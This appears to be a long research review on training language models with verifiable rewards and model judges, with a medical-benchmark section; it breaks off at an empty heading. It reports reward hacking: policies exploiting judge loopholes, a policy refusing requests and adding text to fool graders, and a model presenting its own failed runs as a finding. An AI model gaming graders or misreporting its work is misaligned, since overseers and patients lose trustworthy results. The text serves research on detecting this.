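Companies have now trained far larger models on many more tasks than these experiments used. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six such models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

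The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style. But Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

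In November, Epoch published a further evaluation, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark results can therefore differ considerably at real work.

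Skeptics would expect this pattern, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training. The companies don't train only on checkable tasks, and their models differ in size and data. Open-ended tasks may also be harder, for people as well as models.

Another Epoch test is more relevant to Patel's argument about repetition. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. A program can measure how well a new method works, but each attempt requires an experiment, and the tests cost thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Patel expects models to struggle on tasks like this, which are checkable but expensive to repeat, though a lack of original ideas would explain the result equally well.

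### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would change only the training tasks and have people judge the results on work that no program can check:

1. Researchers start with identical copies of one model and train them on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of checkable task, with the same total amount of training.
2. Two further copies serve as controls. One learns only to follow answer formats, and the other gets random rewards. Cheng and colleagues note that random rewards can improve the mathematics scores of some models, especially Qwen, so a gain alone does not prove that the model learned from the tasks.
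3. Another copy gets the same amount of training but spends part of it on open-ended tasks graded by a judge.
4. Experts compare the copies' work without knowing which copy produced it. Tenancy lawyers would judge replies to tenants, for example, and editors would judge stories. None of the copies trains on these tasks, apart from the one in step 3.
5. The researchers repeat the experiment with larger models and with models from several developers.

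If the experts' ratings keep rising as more kinds of checkable task are added to training, and approach those of the copy trained with a judge, the optimists are right. The skeptics are right if the ratings level off while scores on checkable tasks keep rising. The open-ended tasks should include some subjects that are rare in the model's pretraining data, since Guru's results suggest that performance on common subjects improves after almost any training.

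The same design could test Patel's argument. Two copies would train on equally checkable tasks, but one could retry each situation many times while the other had a single attempt. Researchers could also cut the reasoning short, as Yu and colleagues did, to see whether any improvement on the open-ended tasks depends on that reasoning.

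## Whether a model judge holds up when another model is trained against it

If skill learned on checkable tasks doesn't carry over well enough to open-ended ones, developers have to train on open-ended tasks directly, with a model as the judge. Most tests of judges use a fixed set of answers. In training, though, the policy changes in response to the judge's scores, so a judging error that was rare at the start can become common. How much damage an error does depends largely on whether the policy can learn to trigger it.

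### Random errors mostly slow learning

As the comparison of verifiers noted, random errors multiply the training signal by 1 minus the shares of wrong answers passed (the false positive rate, FPR) and right answers failed (the false negative rate, FNR). To see why, let *p* be the probability that the policy's answer is right. If the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right, the expected reward is

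*p* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR = FPR + (1 − FNR − FPR) × *p*

If the judge passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, the expected reward is 0.2 + 0.7*p*, where *p* is the probability that an answer is right. GRPO removes the constant 0.2 when it subtracts the group's mean. A right answer still earns 0.7 more than a wrong one on average, so the update keeps its direction and shrinks to 0.7 of its size.

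*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers to (1 − FNR − FPR) ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. When half the answers are right, these error rates reduce the gap from 2.00 to 1.41, still a factor of about 0.7. When only 5% are right, the gap falls from 4.59 to 1.65, a factor of 0.36, so the same judge weakens learning more on hard prompts.

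Rad and colleagues also derive how the share of wrong answers, *w*, changes during training:

rate of change of *w* = −η × (1 − FNR − FPR) ÷ σ × *w*²(1 − *w*)²

Here η is the learning rate. If 1 − FNR − FPR is positive, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero. If it is zero, the share has no systematic trend, and if it is negative, the share rises toward one. False fails also slow the last part of training. Without them, doubling the training time eventually cuts the remaining errors to a quarter, but with them it only cuts them to half.

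Experiments with a 3B model on Python problems matched the predicted turning point at zero, but false passes did more harm than false fails. Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 20.8 with clean rewards. With noise that cut the signal to 0.3, the score was 16.0 when false fails were more common and 14.6 when false passes were more common.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how random reward errors affect the training of an 8B model on basic Python problems. They sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of responses, which also reverses every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability *e*, the average advantage is 1 − 2*e* times the original. At 30% noise the multiplier is 0.4, yet the final score was only about 2 points lower than with clean rewards. The score dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise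 because there were only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change in score from clean rewards runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Other models tolerate less noise in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

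Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30B judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4B judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's marks kept rising. There was only one run per judge, but random errors can't easily explain the decline.

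### Errors that depend on what the policy writes

Suppose a judge passes any reply to the tenant that cites a statute, and 20% of the policy's wrong replies cite one. The false positive rate is 20%, as in the first example. But a wrong reply with a citation always earns the reward, so training makes citations more common until nearly every wrong reply passes.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors of this kind to a perfect checker for long sums of decimals. One version of the checker passed any response containing a particular polite opening word, and another passed any response containing the name of a programming language. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with the polite word and 0.6% with the programming language.

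The difference came from the behavior that accompanied each word. When the policy added the polite word, it still mostly did the sum correctly, but once every response passed, the reward did little to improve it further. When it named the programming language, it wrote something that looked like code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the "conditional advantage", the average advantage that responses with a given feature would earn from a perfect checker. Features that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Common features with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare features with a negative one tended to disappear.

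The checker's error rate before training poorly predicted the results of training. A checker that accepted answers within a margin on either side of the correct one caused a plateau. One that accepted only the answers on one side made fewer errors but gave worse results, because it pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

False fails did much less harm than false passes. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the arithmetic. Despite false fails, a policy can often find a right answer that the judge accepts, but false passes let it earn reward without finding one.

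### Which loophole a policy finds

Real judges have loopholes as crude as these. Some verifiers, for example, accept a lone bracket as an answer. Gupta and Joshi report average false positive rates of 80.6% for Llama 3 70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o when the answers were stray symbols or generic opening phrases. Larger judges weren't consistently harder to fool. In one training run, 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as the same empty phrase. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into blank answers.

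An audit of the judge alone doesn't predict which loophole a policy will use. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose multiplying two measurements:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

The training used 256 responses per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times per step. One that appears in 0.3% of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge rejects it more often.

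The team tested 14 known patterns and seven judges with a 1.5B policy. The policy's natural responses almost never contained the patterns (19 of 174,760), so the team first fine-tuned it to produce each one at a chosen rate. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. For six further runs, the team recorded predictions before training of which pattern the policy would exploit and approximately when, and all six were correct.

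A more accurate judge could also be easier to exploit. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was trained from was 93.3% accurate, and the policy exploited that model in one of three runs. Another judge accepted almost none of the patterns, and no policy exploited it.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses on these problems and about 64% on easy ones, so a successful trick earned an advantage of about 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one. This is a concern for open-ended training because developers need judges most for tasks the policy does badly.

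Because the team planted the patterns, the experiment shows which known loophole prevails, but it is weaker evidence of how often exploitation would start on its own. Control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The problems also had whole-number answers, so an empty response was easy to recognize as a trick.

### Biases that resemble good writing

In open-ended tasks, a feature that wrongly raises a judge's score may also appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to a rubric judge. A second judge checked for one feature, such as self-praise, and added 0.5 to the reward when the feature was present, so they could track the original rubric score separately.

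They trained a 4B policy on instruction following and on health conversations, with four biases for each. The policy exploited six of the eight biases. The table compares when exploitation began with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones.

| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
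| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature already accompanied good answers, since training for quality also made the feature more common. This fits Egashira and colleagues' result for rare features. It also means a short run can look safe because the policy hasn't found the bias yet.

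Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. Training on instructions with the same bonus lowered the IFBench score from 31.7 to 23.7, but the score on Arena-Hard, where a model picks the better answer, stayed at about 10. A judge used for evaluation can therefore miss the same faults as the judge used for training.

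### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, trained policies against the smaller models, and used the large model to measure how the policies' quality rose and then declined.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated this design with modern judges. They used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the reference and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores from 0 to 9, some directly and some after reasoning. The two kinds of trained judges agreed with the reference about equally well on a fixed set of answers.

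The two kinds of judge behaved very differently in policy training. When the policy was trained against judges that didn't reason, the reference model's scores for it fell as the training reward rose, as before. Giving these judges rubrics written by the reference model didn't solve the problem. A policy trained against judges that reasoned earned high scores from the reference model too, which at first looks like success.

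The team read the responses and found that the policy had learned to decline requests and add text that led the grader to rate the refusals as correct. This fooled the reference model even though its instructions warned about such tricks. It also fooled GPT-4.1, the standard judge for Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, which preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The policy was an 8B model, so even a much smaller policy can fool a judge.

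This weakens the case for judges trained to reason, which is based mostly on their accuracy on fixed answers. It also makes win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard weaker evidence unless someone reads the responses. The blind human comparisons by Bhaskar and colleagues and by Motwani and colleagues are more reliable because people read the responses, although the comparisons are small.

### Weak and strong judges with the same rubrics

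*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, is the most detailed study of rubric training. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, also the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

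Every 25 steps, the team identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four, the share is 40%. This measure is conservative because a criterion counts as rejected only if all three members reject it.

| Training judge | Subject | False passes before training (% of all judgments) | New credits the panel rejected (%) |
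|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 10.3 | Rose from 39 to 65 |
| Weak | Science | 19.8 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
| Strong | Medicine | 4.8 | Stayed between 15 and 21 |
| Strong | Science | 5.5 | Stayed between 19 and 28 |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. The share of new credits that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Part of that rise may reflect fewer genuine improvements late in training, which would make mistakes a larger share of new credits. But the score on HealthBench, which neither the judge nor the panel marked, fell from a peak of 29.3% at step 200 to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it ended at 31.6%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher panel scores, but their share of rejected credits rose just as much.

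The judges made three kinds of mistake, in similar proportions:

- They passed a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them (36%). A reply to the tenant might mention that a deadline exists but not give the date.
- They credited a point that the answer only implied (35%).
- They accepted a related point, or a mention of the general topic, in place of the specific claim (29%).

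The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the two judges made similar kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. This suggests that rubric writers could prevent some mistakes by splitting compound criteria and stating exactly what an answer must include.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Training with a strong judge did not guarantee better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three-model panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

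On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's score rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. Its answers became 2.8 times as long.

The rubrics help explain this. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on things to include, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6% was on avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. If a rubric gives the tenant's adviser points for mentioning deadlines, evidence, mediation and small claims court, the adviser loses no points by adding three more paragraphs, even if one of them is wrong.

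It is less certain that the answers were really worse. The prompt for the comparison without rubrics listed conciseness and relevance among the qualities to score, and told the judges to favor a short accurate answer over a longer one with several errors. A different prompt might have produced a smaller reversal. The drop in factual correctness is more serious, because patients need accurate answers whatever their length. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel agreed with medical and science experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another, but they used answers from older GPT-4 models. The link between the rubrics' weights and the decline is also only a correlation.

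Negative criteria lowered the HealthBench score in Li and colleagues' experiments, which is evidence against the obvious remedy of giving faults more weight. But HealthBench may be a poor test of this remedy. Mahmoud and colleagues calculate that 76.1% of the weight in its rubrics is on things to include, so its score would understate the improvement in a policy that learned to leave out false or irrelevant claims.

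### Knowing when to stop

Developers can limit exploitation of the judge by stopping training before it gets worse, but they can't use the training reward to decide when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the reward was highest at or near the end. Having three frontier models mark every checkpoint is a better guide but costs much more.

The team's cheaper signal uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write answers, then calculate how probable the same answers are when the policy can't see the rubric:

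gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

If the tokens typically have a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is about −0.22. A gap closer to zero means the policy writes more as if it could see the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the strong judge, the gap was still closing near the end of training.

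In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at this signal lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, while stopping at the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. But the signal measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect faults the rubric leaves out. It gave no warning in the medical run where judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

Wang and colleagues also tried using an AI agent as a monitor. It compares early and late responses in the training logs and looks for a habit that becomes more common. It detected exploitation in all six of their runs, though its timing was off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that read one step at a time missed three of the six. Every run contained exploitation, so this test doesn't measure false alarms. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) found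 that, in programming tasks with flawed tests, questioning the policy about what the tests would accept could predict cheating while it was still rare.

### How far the other remedies go

Using a better judge is the most reliable improvement, but it does not fix incomplete rubrics. Better judges also cost more, so developers still use weak ones.

Fixing a judge's known weaknesses helps for a while. Gupta and Joshi describe a team that retrained a judge on the empty answers it had wrongly accepted. The average number of false passes per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had collapsed did so again. But a new search still found strings that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block a single pattern in four runs, the policy exploited another one each time. Blocking the pattern the policy would otherwise have exploited first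 delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps.

Model judges used together are less independent than they seem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine frontier models made such similar mistakes that their combined votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. Mathematical corrections for known error rates recover some accuracy when errors are random, but no one has tested them against errors that a policy can exploit.

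Occasional use of a perfect checker helped more in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Using it once every ten steps prevented most plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. For medical or legal answers, the nearest equivalent would be experts marking a share of the training data. With R1-Zero's 512 responses per step, marking one step in ten of a 500-step run would take about 25,600 expert marks, which is expensive but possible for a large company. Marking every second step would take 128,000. Updating rubrics during training could also help with new faults, provided the added criteria are correct.

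Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defense against exploitable false passes during reinforcement learning, and each covered one task or a few models. Developers therefore have better evidence about how judges fail than about how to protect them.

### What would settle the question

So far, strong judges have been shown to hold up only in short runs. Exploitation did not grow in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs of fewer than 500 steps, but R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps against a fixed rule. This comparison is rough because steps differ in size. Still, short runs may miss some exploitation, since Wang and colleagues' policy took more than 450 steps to find some biases.

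A convincing test would train copies of one model against a weak and a strong judge, with several runs per judge, each lasting thousands of steps. Doctors would compare answers from regular checkpoints with the original model's, without knowing which was which, and would count factual errors separately from matters of style. The researchers would also measure how often each judge wrongly passes the trained model's latest answers, since accuracy on older answers is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones.

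If the doctors' preference for the trained policy keeps rising with the reward, the judge is holding up. If their preference peaks and then falls while the judge still applies the rubric correctly, the rubric is the problem and a stronger judge won't fix it. The same comparison would show whether the panel preferred the original medical answers because they were shorter or because training had made the advice worse.

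## Medicine: examination scores, graded conversations and clinicians' judgments

Developers measure medical models in three main ways. Examination questions are cheap to mark but very different from clinical practice. Conversations graded against doctors' criteria are closer to it. The most direct method is to have clinicians compare answers without knowing who or what wrote them, but clinicians' time is expensive and few developers have done this.

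### Training on examination questions

Early attempts to extend RLVR to medicine used licensing and entrance examinations. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions and discarded the easy and ambiguous ones. Because a model can guess from a list of options without reasoning properly, they had GPT-4o rewrite the rest as about 40,000 open questions. GPT-4o also marked the answers. In a manual check of marks from the reinforcement learning stage, it was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 74.5% for exact matching.

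The team first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to half the questions, then used reinforcement learning on the other half. A right answer received a reward of 1, a wrong one 0.1, and a response without reasoning 0. Average accuracy on a set of medical tests rose from 55.4% to 59.8% after fine-tuning and to 63.9% after reinforcement learning. The 70B version's accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.0% and then to 73.4%.

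*Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3B Qwen2.5 base model without worked solutions, using about 10,000 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing examination. The reward was 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted response. The trained model did about as well on MedQA as a model fine-tuned on the answers, and about 8 points better on health questions from MMLU-Pro.

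The policy's reasoning was less impressive. Partway through training, it started opening its chain of thought with a statement such as "The correct answer is C" and then justifying it. When the team penalized this, the policy found other ways to reveal the answer early. It also never learned to check its own work, which R1-Zero had learned to do from mathematics.

*Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained AlphaMed using GRPO and the same kind of right-or-wrong reward on about 19,000 multiple-choice questions. AlphaMed started from the same Llama models as HuatuoGPT-o1, so the table compares the 8B versions directly. Scores are in percent.

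| Test | Before training | HuatuoGPT-o1 | AlphaMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7 | 72.6 | 76.2 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance examinations) | 56.2 | 60.4 | 64.5 |
| PubMedQA (questions about research papers) | 75.2 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 58.7 | 63.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA, medical questions | 42.7 | 55.4 | 58.4 |
| MedXpertQA (difficult clinical cases) | 13.0 | 16.8 | 22.1 |

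AlphaMed did better without any worked solutions. The 70B version's score rose from 78.4% to 87.5% on MedQA and from 21.3% to 32.6% on MedXpertQA.

One of the team's experiments makes these gains harder to interpret. A model trained only on questions that the starting model had answered correctly in all five attempts still beat HuatuoGPT-o1 on MedXpertQA. Those questions can't have taught it much medicine, so the training probably helped it use what it already knew or answer in the expected form. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that high scores on these benchmarks may not reflect genuine reasoning.

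Multiple-choice tests can show that a model knows medical facts and can apply them to a complete description of a case, but not whether it would have obtained that description itself. An examination question about chest pain supplies the electrocardiogram, while a person at home may write only "my chest hurts". The model then has to ask how long the pain has lasted, recognize an emergency and explain what to do.

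MedQA also no longer separates the best models. In September 2026, a model from OpenEvidence, which makes AI tools for clinicians, became the first to score 100%, according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026).

### How HealthBench grades a conversation

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health worker. The model writes the next reply, and a judge checks it against criteria written for that conversation. The 262 doctors who helped build the test wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. The criteria describe things a good reply should include or faults in a reply, and cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions.

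In one of the harder prompts, an obstetrics trainee describes a patient who is 32 weeks pregnant and has gestational diabetes. Her fasting glucose is about 105 mg/dl on 16 units of insulin, and the guideline recommends more treatment above 95 mg/dl. The trainee asks whether to raise the dose to 20 units. A good reply must answer the question and warn about low blood sugar.

GPT-4.1 grades the replies. OpenAI compared the model's grades with doctors' and found that they agreed about as often as doctors agree with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This is good evidence that the model can apply the criteria, but it doesn't show that the criteria cover everything that matters in a reply.

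A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions and adjusts scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). About a third of its examples come from doctors deliberately looking for weaknesses in models (Becker's Physician Leadership, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). When the benchmark launched in April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT designed for clinicians, while doctors' own replies scored 43.7 (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 at 66.0.

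### Baichuan's simulated patients and generated rubrics

*Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a 32B medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan. After fine-tuning, it went through three stages of reinforcement learning:

1. The policy answered questions with a single right answer, and a rule marked them.
2. It answered open medical questions, and a judge graded each reply against a generated rubric.
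3. It held conversations with a simulated patient. A second model wrote new criteria to suit each point in the conversation, and the judge used them to grade the next reply.

Baichuan built the simulated patients from anonymized medical records and gave them personalities and social backgrounds. For example, a patient with little money might resist an expensive treatment. A separate component compared the patient's replies with the record to stop the patient from contradicting it or volunteering details before the policy asked.

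Medical experts selected criteria and gave them weights from −10 to 10 to train the model that wrote the rubrics. Baichuan reports that the model's criteria were consistent with the experts' 92.7% of the time. But GPT-4.1 judged the consistency, and two criteria counted as consistent if they assessed the same aspect of a reply, so the figure doesn't show that the generated criteria had the right doses or guidelines.

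Baichuan also found a likely reason negative criteria had caused trouble in other rubric experiments. When asked whether a reply met a negative criterion, the judge often assessed whether the reply was good instead of whether it contained the fault. Giving the judge separate instructions for positive and negative criteria made the grading more reliable.

The model scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with 46.2 for GPT-5. On the full test it scored 60.1, about the same as the 59.8 that OpenAI reports for o3.

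Baichuan trained this model on rubrics that closely resemble HealthBench's. Both use weighted positive and negative criteria that are written for a particular conversation and checked by a language model. Baichuan also used part of HealthBench to test a reward for shorter answers. A high HealthBench score therefore partly reflects how well the model learned to satisfy this kind of rubric. The gain reported in *Rubrics as Rewards* has the same weakness.

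*Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) reports keeping the training and test prompts separate, which prevents a model from memorizing the test. The model can still learn that adding another warning usually earns points.

### Adding a check on facts

Baichuan's next report, *Baichuan-M3* (2026), says that the earlier method was highly susceptible to reward hacking. The policy had learned to write long answers, use defensive stock phrases and invent details. The company responded by adding expert-reviewed criteria that targeted faults in the policy's recent answers, and by checking facts separately.

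The fact checker splits an answer into individual claims, searches medical sources and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. The reward is

reward = rubric score − λ × (weighted share of claims refuted or uncertain)

λ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−50 × (rubric score − 0.85)))

Claims more central to the answer have more weight. The penalty is almost zero at a rubric score of 0.75, half strength at 0.85 and almost full strength at 0.95. Baichuan made the penalty increase with the rubric score because strict penalties can teach a policy to write short, overcautious answers if they are applied before it has learned to reason well.

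The formula can give a less accurate answer a higher reward. Suppose one answer has a rubric score of 0.90 and a fifth of its claims, by weight, are unsupported. Its reward is 0.90 − 0.92 × 0.2, or about 0.72. Another answer with a rubric score of 0.75 and half of its claims unsupported gets a higher reward, about 0.75.

Even so, the fact checker made the finished model more accurate.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims (%) | Uncertain claims (%) |
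|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73 | 5.43 |
| Baichuan-M3 without the fact penalty | 66.2 | 4.68 | 3.64 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45 | 2.07 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 63.3 | 2.37 | 2.78 |

The penalty nearly halved the share of refuted claims but lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. A developer choosing between the two versions of M3 by HealthBench score would pick the one that made more false claims. Baichuan measured accuracy with a stricter version of the checker it had used in training, so an independent test might show a smaller improvement.

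M3 scored 44.4 on HealthBench Hard. Baichuan calls this the best result to date, although its earlier report lists GPT-5 at 46.2. OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5.2, so these results don't show how M3 compares with the best models at the end of 2026.

Baichuan compared M3 with doctors on ScanBench, its own test of 303 simulated consultations. Each case has a checklist of 20 to 35 points to ask the patient about, and GPT-4.1 checks how many the conversation covers. M3 scored 74.9 on this measure and GPT-5.2 scored 62.5. Hospital doctors with at least five years' experience scored more than 20 points below M3. Baichuan trained M3 to cover this kind of list, while an experienced doctor may skip questions that wouldn't change the diagnosis. M3's score of 74.4 for the final diagnosis is more informative because it depends on a known answer.

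### Errors that the criteria miss

If doctors' criteria captured clinical quality well, adding a serious mistake to an answer should lower its score. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this on HealthBench and two similar benchmarks. They had o3 answer the questions, then used another model to insert a single error, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care. The benchmark's own rubric graded both versions, and the team calculated

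detection = (share of pairs where the original scored higher) + ½ × (share of ties)

A value of 1 means that the original always scored higher on the rubric, and 0.5 is chance. HealthBench reached only 0.599, which is about what would result if the original won 30% of comparisons, the altered answer won 10% and 60% were ties. Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 of the pairs and judged in 80.3% of their assessments that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The errors that the rubrics detected least well included wrong doses and wrong thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target. A rubric may give credit for recommending the right drug but not specify the right dose, so an answer that multiplies the dose by 100 can still get full marks.

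HealthBench Professional was close to chance, probably in part because its cases had only about two criteria each, compared with about 11 in the HealthBench sample. This weakens the comparison in which models outscored doctors. The models' replies met more of the criteria, but that is weak evidence that they contained fewer dangerous mistakes.

A checker that searched outside sources caught many errors that rubrics missed, flagging the inserted error in about 78% of 380 pairs with tied scores. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, and no one verified whether those claims were wrong. If Baichuan's checker raises many false alarms, its penalty could discourage correct advice.

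The inserted errors are artificial, and a model trained on rubrics may make different ones. But the experiment shows that training on such rubrics would often not penalize a wrong dose. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubric training made medical answers more complete but less accurate.

### What clinicians have judged so far

Baichuan had medical experts compare M2 with GPT-OSS-120B on 57 difficult cases from specialist meetings at leading Chinese hospitals. The table shows how often they preferred M2.

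| Aspect | M2 preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| Communication | 67 |
| Examination | 45 |
| Diagnosis | 43 |
| Treatment | 37 |
| Safety | 34 |

M2 led on all five aspects, and some of the remaining judgments were ties. The experts preferred it most often for communication, where they liked its structure and brevity, and least often for treatment and safety. If each case counts once, the 34% for safety has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Baichuan doesn't report whether the experts knew which model wrote each answer. It attributes part of M2's advantage to a closer fit with Chinese guidelines, which may come from its medical training texts rather than its rubric rewards.

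*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) has a stronger design. Sixteen physicians scored answers to 85 cases about care after leaving the hospital, without knowing whether a doctor or an AI system, Healink, had written them. They rated Healink's answers above other doctors' answers. But Healink adds a framework of cooperating agents to existing language models, so we can't tell from this result whether a particular kind of reinforcement learning helps.

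Other studies compare training methods but rely on automatic tests. *ClinAlign* (2026) trains models on the same 7,034 medical questions, each with one of three kinds of rubric (written automatically, revised by physicians or based on general principles), and compares the models on benchmarks including HealthBench. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses HealthBench and MedQA, without human subjects, to study how rubric rewards change medical answers.

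None of these studies isolates the effect of the training method on clinicians' judgments. There appears to be no published study in which blinded physicians compare answers from the same medical model with and without rubric training. The evidence that the training produces answers clinicians would judge better is therefore weak, even though the gains on examinations and HealthBench are large.

### A blinded test of rubric training

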